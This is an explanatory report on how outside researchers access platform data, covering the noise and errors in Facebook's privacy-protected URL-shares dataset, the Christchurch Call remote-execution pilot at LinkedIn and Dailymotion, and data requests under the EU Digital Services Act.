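Both turning points coincided with changes to Facebook's recommender system. In 2018 the company gave more weight to posts that were likely to attract comments and reshares. In 2020 it apparently stopped boosting reshares but still favoured comments. Extreme users comment more than moderates do, so the team suggested that rewarding comments could spread more extreme material. But the 2020 change also coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the data cannot separate their effects. The data also cannot show whether most users changed their habits or a small group of very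 active users drove the trend.

The added noise was trivial by comparison. The totals the team divided by had signal-to-noise ratios above 100,000, and the uncertainty in the political averages was about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team achieved this precision by leaving out less popular sites, whose counts had too little usable signal, so the findings apply only to news sites with large audiences.

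Cointet, Cardon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem*, also used the dataset to estimate how popular 421 French outlets were on Facebook. They judged the noise low enough for reliable estimates, and found that far-right, far-left and conspiracy-minded outlets had limited audiences.

### Questions that the noise makes hard or impossible

What researchers can learn about a small disinformation campaign depends on whether they already know which links belong to it. Suppose they know of 300 links that each got 200 American likes in their first month. The links got 60,000 likes in total, and the noise in that total is about 4,300, so researchers could measure the campaign's overall reach quite well.

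They could learn much less about who liked the links. If very conservative women aged 65 and over gave 600 of those likes, the noise in that group's total would be about 380. The margin of error around the estimate would typically run from below zero to more than 1,300. Small groups are hard to study even when the researcher combines hundreds of links.

Finding an unknown campaign is harder still. A link's count of American likes in its first month has noise of about 250. By chance, about 50,000 of the original 38 million links would show at least 740 more likes than they really received. A search for links with suspiciously high engagement would turn up many of these, and the researcher would have to separate them from the real cases by other means. Meta forbids one obvious method, scraping the links. The tables also omit account names and give the timing of users' actions only to the month,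 so even without the noise a researcher could not see the same accounts posting together.

Many machine-learning methods also perform poorly because they need accurate individual rows. Clustering, for example, groups rows with similar values, but two rows with the same true number of likes will typically differ by about 30 in the published table, which is more than the real difference between most rows. Taking logarithms, which is often used for very uneven counts, fails on the negative numbers that noise can produce. Evans and King's correction does not solve these problems because it corrects the variances of whole columns and leaves each row as noisy as before.

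Medians and quartiles are hard to estimate for a similar reason. If every true like count were zero, the middle half of the published values would still run from about −15 to 15. Meta turned down many requests for exact figures because it wanted to save its privacy budget.

Adding noise to every cell in advance is an inefficient way to answer any one question. The total of 50,000 likes had noise with a standard deviation of 2,200 because it combined 10,000 random numbers. If Facebook had calculated the total from the raw records and added noise once, a standard deviation of 22 would have hidden a single like just as well, and about 50 would have given Facebook's usual protection to somebody who had liked five of the links. However, Facebook would have had to know the question first, and each further answer would have used more of the privacy budget. *Differentially Private Linear Regression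 and Synthetic Data Generation with Statistical Guarantees* proposes a private form of regression with valid confidence intervals, and a way to generate synthetic data that give matching results. The method suits analyses with a small or moderate number of variables.

### How to check a question in advance

If the data owner has published the noise levels, a researcher can find out before applying for the data whether the noise is too great for their question. One such question is whether Americans aged 65 and over like misleading health articles more than accurate ones.

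1. **Choose the links without using the noisy counts.** A list of the links with the most recorded likes will favour those with lucky noise. Fact-checkers' ratings could supply 500 misleading articles and 500 accurate ones.

2. **Count the cells and calculate the noise.** For one age group in one month, each link has 18 cells, for three genders and six political groups. That makes 9,000 cells for each set of articles, with noise of 22 × √9,000, or about 2,090. The noise in the difference between the two sets is √2 times as large, or about 2,950.

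3. **Compare the noise with the smallest difference that would matter.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs to be about 2.8 times the noise, which is 8,300 likes here. If the accurate articles got 20,000 likes, the misleading ones would need about 40% more. With 2,000 links in each set, 20% more would be enough.

4. **Simulate the whole analysis.** The researcher invents plausible true counts, including the ordinary variation between articles, then adds the published noise and runs the planned code many times. This is especially important for ratios and regressions, where a simple comparison of signal and noise can miss bias. If the results are often far from the answer built into the invented data, the researcher needs more links, a broader question or another form of access.

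## How half of the US users went missing and how such errors can be caught

The full dataset, released in February 2020, left out about half of Facebook's US users, and the company did not admit this until September 2021. Researchers can allow for the noise and the inclusion threshold, which Facebook disclosed, but they could not allow for a mistake that Facebook had failed to notice.

The missing users rarely interacted with political Pages, so Facebook could not estimate their politics and gave them no score. Facebook had inadvertently kept only the actions of users with a score, according to a note in *Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021). That paper used the dataset to study which Americans see and share unreliable news. The error did not affect data on other countries, where the tables do not group users by politics.

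### How the error came to light

In August 2021 Facebook published figures on the most popular posts on its platform. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) identifies the publication as the Widely Viewed Content Report. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the figures with the dataset and found that they did not match. He told Facebook. Meta's guidance discourages researchers from comparing the dataset with other sources, because Meta says it knows of none that would support valid conclusions.

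Facebook and Social Science One told Guess's team about the error on 8 September. Two days later, Facebook admitted the mistake and apologised on a monthly call with about three dozen researchers, as The Washington Post's *Facebook admits it bungled data it shared with social scientists* (2021) reports. A spokeswoman blamed "a technical error" and said the company had told affected partners proactively. She did not explain how the filter got into the software or why nobody at Facebook had noticed it.

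King told The Washington Post that all data contain errors but that this was a big one. At least 110 researchers had received the faulty data, and dozens of papers relied on them. Persily called it an outrage and said it showed why governments should force companies to build secure ways of sharing data. On the call, Facebook said only about 30% of the people using the dataset relied on US data, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Some of those people said they had lost months of work and that doctoral degrees were at risk. One worried that Facebook was undermining the research on purpose.

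News of the error came two weeks after a conference published *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021). The researchers added a warning to the first page that their results described only the half of US users with political scores. They had already written that they could not verify how the dataset had changed over time, because they worked on Facebook's servers and had kept no earlier version.

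Guess's team repeated its analysis on the corrected data and published a revised paper in February 2022. Many estimates changed slightly, but the patterns stayed the same. The team also calculated that the faulty tables had contained 77.3% of the shares of news links and 59.1% of the views, so the missing half of users accounted for less than a quarter of the sharing and about two-fifths of the viewing.

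The faulty tables held 77.4% of the shares of credible news and 77.1% of the shares of low-credibility news, so a comparison between the two was almost unaffected. This helps explain why the patterns survived. But any estimate of total views was about 40% too low.

### What the error did to estimates of false news

Allen and colleagues had published their comparison of the Facebook dataset with Nielsen's panel weeks before the announcement. Facebook invited them to review the work and gave them the corrected data. They reported the results in their addendum. The table shows the percentage of clicks from Facebook that went to each kind of site in December 2018.

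| Kind of site | Nielsen panel, all links | Facebook dataset, faulty | Facebook dataset, corrected | Nielsen panel, only links also in the Facebook dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 2.5% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Everything else | 74% | 52% | 57% | 55% |

The corrected figure for false news is lower, so the missing users must have clicked on false news less than the others. If they made half of the clicks in the dataset, for example, about 4% of their clicks went to false news. The omission therefore made Facebook look worse than it was.

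But the error did not have this effect on every measure. Guess's team found that the faulty tables held 59.4% of the views of credible news and 56.7% of the views of low-credibility news, which made Facebook look very slightly better. The two studies used different lists of sites, and one counted clicks on all links while the other counted views of news. Even a researcher who knew that half the users were missing could not have guessed which way a particular result would move.

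The filter raised Facebook's apparent rate of false news by nearly half. This is some evidence against sabotage, since a company trying to look good would be unlikely to choose such a filter, but it does not show that Facebook took reasonable care.

Correcting the error left most of the gap, because the threshold alone raises the panel's figure from 2.5% to 7%, as the last column shows. Allen and colleagues got 7% again when they kept only the panel's links with more than 100 public shares on CrowdTangle.

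The exact agreement at 7% is partly luck. The matched part of the panel contained only about 21 clicks on false news, so from sampling error alone the figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 9.5%. The panel also covered only desktop computers. The case for the threshold is still strong, because Facebook's researchers found the same bias in records that outsiders could not see.

They counted 16.2 billion links without the threshold and 38.2 million with it, or about one in 424. The links that met the threshold had nearly half of all public shares. Only 8,660 of the 37,860 links that fact-checkers had marked false met it, but those had 99% of the public shares of false links. The threshold therefore doubled the proportion of public shares that went to false links, from 0.091% to 0.185%. These percentages are far below 7% because they cover only individual links that fact-checkers had examined,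 whereas Allen's team counted everything from 624 websites.

Allen disclosed a financial interest in Facebook, and the company's researchers did the internal count. Because the finding favours Facebook, readers may want evidence from another source, which the comparison with Nielsen provides.

The threshold distorts other subjects too. People may click on an advertisement for shoes without sharing it publicly. Among the 2,000 most popular websites, shops received 7.7% of the clicks from Facebook in the panel and 1.0% in the dataset. Gaming sites received 2.9% and 0.1%, respectively. Political fundraising advertisements aimed at small groups are probably also scarce in the dataset. Comparisons between countries are also risky, because a false story in India can reach 100 public shares much more easily than one in a small country.

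Allen's team suggested dropping the threshold and relying on noise alone. For links whose addresses might be private, Facebook could release the website's name and withhold the rest of the address. Lowering the threshold might not help much, since in the CrowdTangle comparison most of the distortion appeared as soon as a link needed one public share.

### Trends that the threshold created

The threshold can also make activity seem to rise or fall when it has hardly changed. Giglietto and his co-authors describe this in *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, which tracks the monthly numbers of links, shares and comments in 46 countries from 2017 to 2021. The ten countries with the most shares had nearly identical curves. Worldwide, shares and comments fell through 2017, recovered in 2018 and peaked in February and March 2020.

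The peak was largely the end of a trend that had started in mid-2019, well before Covid-19, though someone studying a single country would probably attribute the peak to the pandemic. Giglietto's team attributes the pattern shared across countries to changes in Facebook's recommender system, which altered the chance that a link would reach 100 public shares.

Suppose that 1,000 new links appear each month, and each gets 80 public shares and 800 clicks. Facebook then changes its ranking, which raises both by half, to 120 shares and 1,200 clicks. The true number of clicks on each month's new links rises from 800,000 to 1.2 million. In the dataset, the number rises from almost nothing to almost 1.2 million, because nearly all the links are below the threshold before the change and above it afterwards.

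A change at Facebook is the most likely cause of the curve, since local events probably wouldn't produce the same one in so many countries. We can't tell from the dataset how much of the curve reflects a real increase in sharing. A ranking change can push more links over the threshold and also lead people to share more, and separating the two effects would require monthly counts with no threshold, which only Facebook has.

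### Why differential privacy gave no warning

Differential privacy limits disclosure, and does not require the raw data to be complete.

The faulty filter kept only the actions of users with a political score. If two versions of the raw data differ by one action, their filtered versions differ by at most one action. Adding noise to the filtered data therefore gives the same privacy guarantee, with the same ρ, as adding noise to the full data. The missing users were perfectly protected, since nothing they did could affect the tables. The guarantee would have held even if Facebook had filtered out every user and published only noise.

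The statistical tools for handling the noise do not help either. Bailey and colleagues calculated, with 95% confidence, that links to Fox News had received between 22.2 and 22.3 billion views. That range accounts only for the noise. If the faulty tables included the same share of Fox News views as of news views in general, the true figure was about 38 billion. Evans and King's correction for regressions would also have missed the error, because it subtracts the variance of the noise and assumes the underlying counts are correct.

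### A changing feed inside an experiment

A dataset that includes every user can still mislead if the platform was operating unusually when the company recorded the data. This problem arose in the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a set of experiments that outside academics ran with Meta. In one experiment, led by Andrew Guess and published in *Science* in 2023, some users saw posts in chronological order while a control group kept the usual ranked feed. According to a summary by Fraxanet and colleagues, the chronological feed may have increased users' exposure to untrustworthy political content.

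During the same period, Facebook made temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking. Critics of the experiment used the dataset of shared links to track views of news across the platform. They found that the proportion of views going to untrustworthy sources fell during a period that overlapped with the experiment, and thought the ranking changes were the likely cause. If so, the control group's feed had a smaller proportion of news from untrustworthy sources than Facebook's users normally get.

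Suppose both kinds of feed would normally contain 10 untrustworthy posts in every 1,000. If the emergency measures cut the number in the ranked feed to 8, users with the chronological feed would see 25% more untrustworthy posts than the control group. The experiment would measure that difference correctly, but a reader could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from such posts.

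The experimenters stood by their findings in a published reply. Their paper had already cautioned that the results might have been different outside a polarised election campaign. Random assignment to feeds does make the comparison fair for the months in which it took place. The critics' figures cover all of Facebook, and only links that passed the threshold, so they do not show what the participants saw. But the critics are right to question what the experiment implies about Facebook in ordinary times. Giglietto and Marino (2026) argue in *Beyond the share button*, a study of how sharing led to views between 2017 and 2022, that researchers should study such interventions directly instead of treating them as a fixed background.

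Readers need to know which measures were active on which dates, and how much each changed the feed, to judge how far the result applies. Fraxanet and colleagues cite the case as an example of how undisclosed adjustments can affect well-designed research.

### How to check that data are complete

An external researcher should start by asking the data owner for reference totals, meaning the number of people and records that enter and leave each stage of processing. The owner should also state the rule behind every exclusion. As Fraxanet and colleagues point out, Facebook's dataset does not include the number of users it covers, either in each group or overall. With that figure for the United States, researchers could have compared it with the user numbers Facebook reports to investors. Those numbers combine the US and Canada, but a shortfall of half the US users would still have been obvious.

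The company could release such a total with little risk to privacy. One person changes a count of users by only 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 22 would hide that person as well as it hides a single like, and it would barely change a count of many millions. A greater risk is that the company calculates the total from data that have already passed through the faulty filter. To avoid this, somebody should count the users in the original logs, preferably with separate code.

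Reference totals would also have shown the size of the threshold's effect before anyone published a result. The internal count for Allen's team provided such totals for links and shares in 2021, but not for US users, so it could not have shown that half of them were missing.

Totals within the dataset can also reveal such errors. Facebook's documentation lists a group for US users it could not place politically, and the filter had removed exactly those users. Any counts for that group in the faulty tables would have been only noise. A single cell of noise looks normal, but a total near zero across thousands of cells would have signaled a problem. If the group was missing from the tables, that was also a warning. Buntain told The Washington Post that richer data would have let researchers find the error sooner through routine checks, and he called the problem foreseeable and preventable.

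Comparing the dataset with public reports is the check that worked. Sources rarely agree exactly, since they may cover different dates or define a view differently, so the pattern of differences matters more than any one mismatch. If the dataset has about 60% of the published views for each of twenty popular links, a whole group of people is probably missing. If the ratio varies widely from link to link, the definitions may differ.

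A public report from the same company can repeat the company's mistake, so an independent panel such as Nielsen's is also useful, though it may show that something is wrong without identifying the cause. In July 2021, before anyone had announced the error, Allen's team could explain why the false-news figure rose from 2.5% to 7%, but not why Facebook's data gave 10%. The missing users caused the remaining difference, but at the time there was an innocent explanation because the panel excluded mobile phones.

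Planted test records can identify this error more directly. An auditor gives the company invented users with known actions, and the company runs them through the same software as the real logs. To test for this error, 200 invented users would have no connection to political Pages and another 200 would have many. All 400 would have the same age bracket and gender, and all would publicly share and like the same test link in one month. The finished table should show about 200 likes from users without a political score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 22, a result near zero would be about nine standard deviations too low, and the auditor would know that the software had dropped the users without a score.

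The company should not know in advance which records are tests, or its staff could treat them differently. It must also remove them before releasing the real tables. Test records can only catch a filter that removes users based on a characteristic the auditor thought to vary. For example, an auditor who gave every invented user a full set of political Pages would have missed this filter.

A log of changes to the data and the software helps researchers trace an error once they have found it. Each entry should give the date, the reason for the change and the totals before and after it. EU law now requires companies to supply documentation with the data they give to vetted researchers. Meta's *Overview of URL Shares data tables* states that the company adds new data to Facebook's dataset twice a year without updating the full codebook, though it updates a separate page with the dates covered.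 Bailey and colleagues could see that their version had more records than the published description stated, but could not establish what else had changed.

A log of every filter, with the number of users each one removed, would have revealed the missing users. It would have had to start before the first full release, because no later change caused the problem. The log should also cover changes to the platform. With dated entries for ranking changes, researchers would have known not to attribute the 2020 peak to Covid-19 alone, and readers of the election experiment would have known when the control group's feed was unusual.

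Finally, when someone finds a mistake, the access agreement should require the data owner to tell every recipient by a fixed deadline, describe the cause, estimate how much of the data is affected and supply a corrected version. The owner should also keep the faulty version so that researchers can check which of their results change. Guess's team reported exactly how much activity the faulty tables had contained, which is more useful to readers than a general warning.

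Meta later did much of this for another dataset, on the targeting of political advertisements. Meta's *Updates and differences in the datasets* describes a mistake in the source code that affected less than 12% of the advertisements, and a separate gap that affected less than 15%. The company corrected the mistake and added columns that mark where information is still missing. Researchers can use Meta's sample code to query the old and new tables side by side. Meta also lowered the minimum number of times an advertisement must have appeared on screens from 100 to 1, which added many small advertisements to the dataset.

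## Running researchers' code inside LinkedIn and Dailymotion

In 2023, four external researchers used remote execution to study internal records at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. The project, the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, grew out of an effort to learn whether recommender systems lead people towards violent extremism.

### From the Christchurch attack to a software project

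On 15 March 2019, a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. A New Zealand government report found that material he saw online had helped radicalise him. Two months after the attack, New Zealand Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Dailymotion were among the first companies to adopt it, according to the French Embassy in New Zealand's *Christchurch call*.

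The companies promised, among other things, to review how their algorithms might drive users towards such content. To test for this effect, a research group in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, proposed that companies compare users who had used different versions of a recommender system, and measure from their behaviour whether they responded differently to extremist material. Twitter informally offered to run the study, and suggested doing so as a trial of software from OpenMined, which it had been working with since January 2022. The group recounts these talks in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, which it wrote later that year.

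In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced the initiative. The announcement, which AmCham New Zealand reposted as *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022), gives a planned cost of about US$1.5 million over nine months. OpenMined would build the software and test it on synthetic data, and then trusted partners would try it on real data. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined.

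Twitter was supposed to provide the first real data. Its machine-learning ethics team had published a 2021 study comparing users of the ranked feed with a control group who saw posts in reverse chronological order. The plan was to let outsiders query the data behind that study and try to replicate its findings. This would have been a good test of the software because the expected results were already known.

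Weeks after the announcement, Elon Musk bought Twitter. He fired members of the ethics team and Vijaya Gadde, the legal chief who had spoken for the company at the launch. "The entire team the New Zealand government was planning to work with disappeared," the academic Markus Luczak-Roesch said in the NZ Herald.

Accounts differ on whether any work with Twitter went ahead. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions a collaboration with Twitter similar to the one with Dailymotion. But the UK government case study, *OpenMined*, lists only OpenMined's deployments of the software at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. If any work with Twitter did take place, it does not seem to have produced public findings.

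LinkedIn and Dailymotion were probably chosen more because the companies were willing than because of where extremists gather. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, was already helping fund the project and had said it was exploring a test on another platform. Its launch blog post mentioned LinkedIn as a place where it might use the software. Dailymotion had belonged to the Call since 2019.

### One query from start to finish

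OpenMined wanted to avoid the limits of older kinds of access. Through a company's programming interface, researchers can ask only the questions its engineers have prepared for, and visits to a secure site restrict who can do the work and when. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers write their questions as programs. OpenMined's guide *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, published while the pilot was under way, describes the procedure.

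Suppose a researcher wants to know which industries' job postings LinkedIn puts at the top of people's feeds. The pilot did look at job postings by industry, but the query and counts in this example are invented.

LinkedIn first chooses which data researchers can study. In the pilot, it supplied about 70 million rows on public posts, each recording the top-ranked post in one user's feed in one session, according to OpenDP, which develops differential privacy software. Researchers cannot study anything the company leaves out, such as the second post in the feed. LinkedIn then sets up a PySyft server in its own cloud account and loads the real table and a mock version.

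The researcher logs in, downloads the mock table and writes a Python program using ordinary data-analysis tools. This program counts the rows where the top post was a job posting, grouped by industry. It runs on the mock data, but the resulting counts are meaningless.

The program also has to add noise. LinkedIn required the researchers to use OpenDP's software for this, and its data managers gave each query a privacy budget, which limits ε, the measure of privacy loss. For a count, a standard method is to add Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε. If LinkedIn allowed an ε of 0.1, the scale would be 10, and the reported count would usually be within 30 of a true count of 200,000 healthcare postings. Each session has only one top post, so adding or removing a row changes only one industry's count, and the same 0.1 covers the counts for every industry.

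That much noise hides a single session. Someone who opened LinkedIn 100 times could appear in 100 rows, and hiding all those rows would take 100 times as much noise. The healthcare count would still usually be within 1.5% of the true count, but the count for an industry with only 500 postings would be too noisy to be useful.

Even so, the researcher gets a much better answer than Facebook's method would give, because only the final counts need noise.

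The researcher then submits the program with a description of the project. PySyft ties the code to the table named in the request, so the researcher cannot use an approval to query anything else. A LinkedIn employee reads the code, tests it on the mock data if necessary, and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. The reviewer has to look out for programs that reveal more than they seem to, such as one that appears to return an average but hides somebody's job title in the digits after the decimal point.

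If LinkedIn approves the program, the program runs on the real table. In OpenMined's guide, a company employee runs it, sees the result and then releases the result for the researcher to download. A company that follows this procedure can still withhold the result after seeing it. PySyft can also automatically block a query that would exceed the budget, even if the reviewer has no objection.

A researcher who discovers a mistake has to submit a new program, and running it uses more of the budget. Code written on mock data is likely to contain mistakes. For instance, a program that classifies Dailymotion's videos by English words in their titles might miss most of the French ones. Using some of the budget on simple counts before trying anything complicated is sensible. The first of the four researchers similarly gathered descriptive statistics from both companies' data for the others to build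 on.

By the end, the company knows who the researcher is, what they asked and exactly how they did the analysis. It may also know the answer before the researcher does, which gives it time to prepare a public response or quietly change the system. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined was developing a way for researchers to keep their code private. The company would then learn less about the study, but it would have to rely on automatic safeguards because its staff could no longer check the code for tricks.

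The company can refuse at almost every stage, whereas the researcher can only withdraw. As a partial remedy, the Global Partnership on AI group suggested registering the question and method of its own proposed study before anyone ran the analysis. If researchers publicly registered remote-execution studies in this way, outsiders could at least see which questions went unanswered.

### What the researchers found

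The pilot ended on 11 November 2023, five months later than planned. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia published the technical report in October 2024, when the Digital Services Act already applied. The Global Partnership on AI group had warned in 2022 that even small delays could matter, because early results might inform the laws that governments were then writing.

In the Dailymotion study described by Beers and Toner, researchers proposed to test whether the company's algorithms amplified suggestive videos. Dailymotion's table linked each video's title, tags and identification number to a measure of how much the algorithm recommended it. The researchers submitted their code with an explanation of the method, and Dailymotion approved it. The researchers found that the algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

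How reassuring this is depends on what "disproportionately" means. Suppose suggestive videos make up 5% of the catalogue and 5% of recommendations. The algorithm is neutral relative to the catalogue, but if people who searched for videos themselves would choose suggestive ones only 2% of the time, it recommends them more than twice as often as people would choose them. Researchers can't tell from a log of recommendations what users would have watched under a different system. They need a control group for that, like the one in Twitter's 2021 study.

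The researchers also measured how unevenly the two platforms spread their recommendations. On Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. That works out to about 27 times as many recommendations per video as the other 90% received.

LinkedIn distributed content more evenly, but this does not show that its algorithm is fairer. Many LinkedIn posts mainly interest the author's contacts, while Dailymotion can recommend one popular video to everybody. LinkedIn's table also covered only the top post in each session, so it could not show how the algorithm distributed the rest of the feed.

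OpenMined's case study describes the researchers' answers as accurate, but readers cannot check this because neither OpenMined nor OpenDP gives the privacy budgets or the size of the errors in its account of the pilot. Noise probably made little difference to the 75% figure, which must rest on a very large number of recommendations, but it could have substantially changed any result about a rare type of video.

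Two of the technical report's four authors also had ties to OpenMined. Bandy co-wrote its guide to the procedure, and Buckley was its senior policy manager by February 2025. People with an interest in the software's success therefore helped write the main account of how well it worked, though that is no reason to think the findings are wrong.

The pilot did even less to establish that the data were complete. OpenMined's guide describes five versions of its system, and in the simplest the auditor has to trust that the company has not faked, swapped or tampered with the data. According to Beers and Toner, the pilot used the simplest version. If Dailymotion had accidentally left out half its users, as Facebook did, the researchers would have struggled to notice, because they could not look at any real rows. Dailymotion would have had to approve even a simple check on the number of users.

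### Why the pilot did not study extremist content

OpenMined describes no analyses of terrorist or violent extremist content. According to the launch announcement, the pilot was meant only to build and test tools that might later help with such research, so it did not fall short of its stated goal, but it left the harder problems untested.

One problem is that extremist posts are rare, because platforms remove the ones they find. Stored logs help because they can show who saw a video before the company identified it as extremist and removed it. Suppose only 60 rows out of LinkedIn's 70 million involved such posts. With the noise from the earlier example, the published count would usually fall between 30 and 90, which is just about usable. If LinkedIn wanted to hide everyone's first 100 sessions, the count would be useless.

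The Global Partnership on AI group suggested measuring how users engage with material that is close to extremism but more common, such as hate speech. The Dailymotion study was reasonable preparation for this, because researchers could replace the suggestiveness score with a hatefulness score and keep much of the code. They would still need someone to produce the scores. The group thought that advice from the companies' moderation teams, who build software to detect such content, might be essential.

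Radicalisation would be harder still to study because it happens to a person over time. A table that gives one recommendation score for each video cannot show whether somebody who watched one extreme video was then offered more extreme ones. Researchers would need the sequence of what each user saw and did. A company could load those histories onto a PySyft server, but its reviewers would have to decide whether to approve queries about much more intimate data.

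### Whether privacy, security and intellectual property are still barriers

OpenMined concluded from the pilot that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems." Beers and Toner make the slightly weaker claim that companies can no longer use these concerns as conclusive excuses for refusing access.

The pilot supports part of this. Two companies let outsiders query logs from working recommender systems, and OpenMined says those logs contained both personal and commercially sensitive information. Beers and Toner write that the arrangement avoided extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. OpenMined adds that it relieved them of legal liability. Facebook's negotiations with King and Persily took twenty months, so this would be a considerable improvement. A platform that says it cannot let anyone analyse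 its logs without exposing its users should now have to explain how it differs from LinkedIn.

The case is strongest on privacy, at least for questions about large groups, and weaker on security. The companies could protect themselves by reading every program, which is practical with four researchers but would be slow and expensive with hundreds. Where the researcher's own program adds the noise, as at LinkedIn, somebody also has to check that it does so correctly. The software was also not yet ready for others to use alone. In its case study, OpenMined told interested companies that they would need its help to run a pilot on private data.

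The pilot shows very little about protecting intellectual property. Differential privacy protects individual users but does not hide facts about the company. Noise that conceals one person's viewing leaves the 75% figure almost unchanged, as it must for the research to be useful. If Dailymotion had considered that figure a trade secret, its only protection would have been its right to reject the query. An auditor meant to hold a company to account cannot give the company that right over every question. The researchers also saw logs of what the ranking systems had done but did not examine the models, which are presumably the more valuable secret.

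Participation was voluntary too. The companies chose the data and the budgets, and Beers and Toner acknowledge that the companies could approve or deny every question. Firms that expect embarrassing answers can stay away. RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that Meta and Google sent nobody to the Christchurch Call's summit in Paris the day before the pilot ended. Macron told the BBC that "they don't want to play anymore." Twitter's departure shows that even an enthusiastic company may lose interest when its owner changes.

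The technology may also not have been necessary. The Global Partnership on AI group pointed out that Twitter had carried out its 2021 study without any such software and published the results without disclosing personal data or trade secrets. Twitter's own staff did the analysis. When the group discussed its own proposal with companies and others, the privacy worries were mainly about what outside researchers would see while working inside a company. Few thought the published averages would expose anyone.

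Remote execution deals with that worry well, but better software does not remove other reasons a company may have to refuse, such as the cost of the work or the fear of bad publicity. Beers and Toner therefore want legislation to make companies comply with important research that they would prefer to decline. Soon after the launch, Evan Henshaw-Plath, a technologist who had been involved with a forerunner of Twitter, had told RNZ (2022) that only regulation would change these corporations' behaviour.

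OpenMined's conclusion is therefore too broad. The pilot is good evidence that a platform can answer statistical questions about its logs without exposing its users, and companies now have a weak case for refusing such questions on privacy grounds alone. But no company in the pilot had to answer questions it would rather avoid, so the pilot does not show that a company can do so safely.

### After the pilot

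No second phase seems to have followed. In May 2024, New Zealand's prime minister and Macron moved the Call's coordination to a new non-governmental body, the Christchurch Call Foundation, according to Scoop's *NZ/France PMs Announce Launch Of Christchurch Call Foundation*. OpenMined presented the pilot at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and says it was one of 50 projects chosen from 770 submissions. The project's page for the event, Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025), mentions a hope of turning the pilot into a global research network in "future phases". OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* describes a week of meetings but mentions no agreement to start another phase.

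The foundation still works on platform design and algorithms, but its recent research has turned to chatbots. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, about its test of how 11 chatbots respond to people who are exploring extremist ideas or airing grievances. Researchers can run a test like this by talking to the chatbots, without needing access to a company's logs.

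Paul Ash, the foundation's chief executive, complained in October 2026 that resources had shifted towards AI and that governments, companies and researchers now had fewer places to work together over time on difficult problems. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* (Ash, 2026), he urged leaders not to neglect existing arrangements.

By early 2025, OpenMined had also begun a trial of its software with Reddit to give researchers bulk access to the site's data, according to Beers and Toner.

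## Applying for platform data under the EU Digital Services Act

Facebook, LinkedIn and Dailymotion gave researchers access voluntarily, and each company chose which data to include. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act makes access a legal duty for the largest companies. For non-public data, it also lets a public authority decide who qualifies and what they receive.

The duty applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. There were 28 after ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox were added in August 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Those three have until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. A company that breaks the Act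 can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers.

Researchers can use Article 40 only to study "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures companies take against them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors or people's mental well-being. The researchers themselves can work anywhere in the world, as the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* points out.

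### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12), which has applied since 2023, covers data publicly accessible on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must give them access without undue delay, and in real time if technically possible. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what their research needs. They do not need a university post, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) confirms that staff of non-profit organisations can apply.

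Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as records of what the recommender system showed each user. Only vetted researchers, whom a Digital Services Coordinator has approved for a particular project, can obtain this data. Applicants must meet the conditions for public data, belong to a research organisation and promise to make their results available free of charge. The European Commission's 2025 regulation sets out the procedure, which researchers have been able to use since late October 2025.

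Companies and researchers disagree about which data count as public, according to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk. The distinction matters because the company judges applications for public data and the coordinator judges the rest.

### From the data catalogue to the reasoned request

Suppose a team at a Dutch university suspects that a video platform's autoplay feature leads teenagers to more videos about self-harm. The company ran an A/B test before launching the feature. The team wants the results of that test and a record of the videos the recommender system showed teenagers in each group.

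The team first has to find out what data exist. Each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, describing their structure and the form of access it suggests. The catalogue should cover data related to the risks the company identified in its annual assessments. It need not be complete, and researchers may request data it leaves out.

Researchers will probably have to request data that the catalogues don't list, since Weller called the catalogues so far underdeveloped and superficial. She advised researchers to think about what a company must record to run its service, instead of what its programming interface has offered. Applicants can also cite the regulation's examples, which include A/B test results, recommendation data and logs of changes to moderation systems. The Dutch team could therefore ask for the autoplay test even if the catalogue mentioned no tests.

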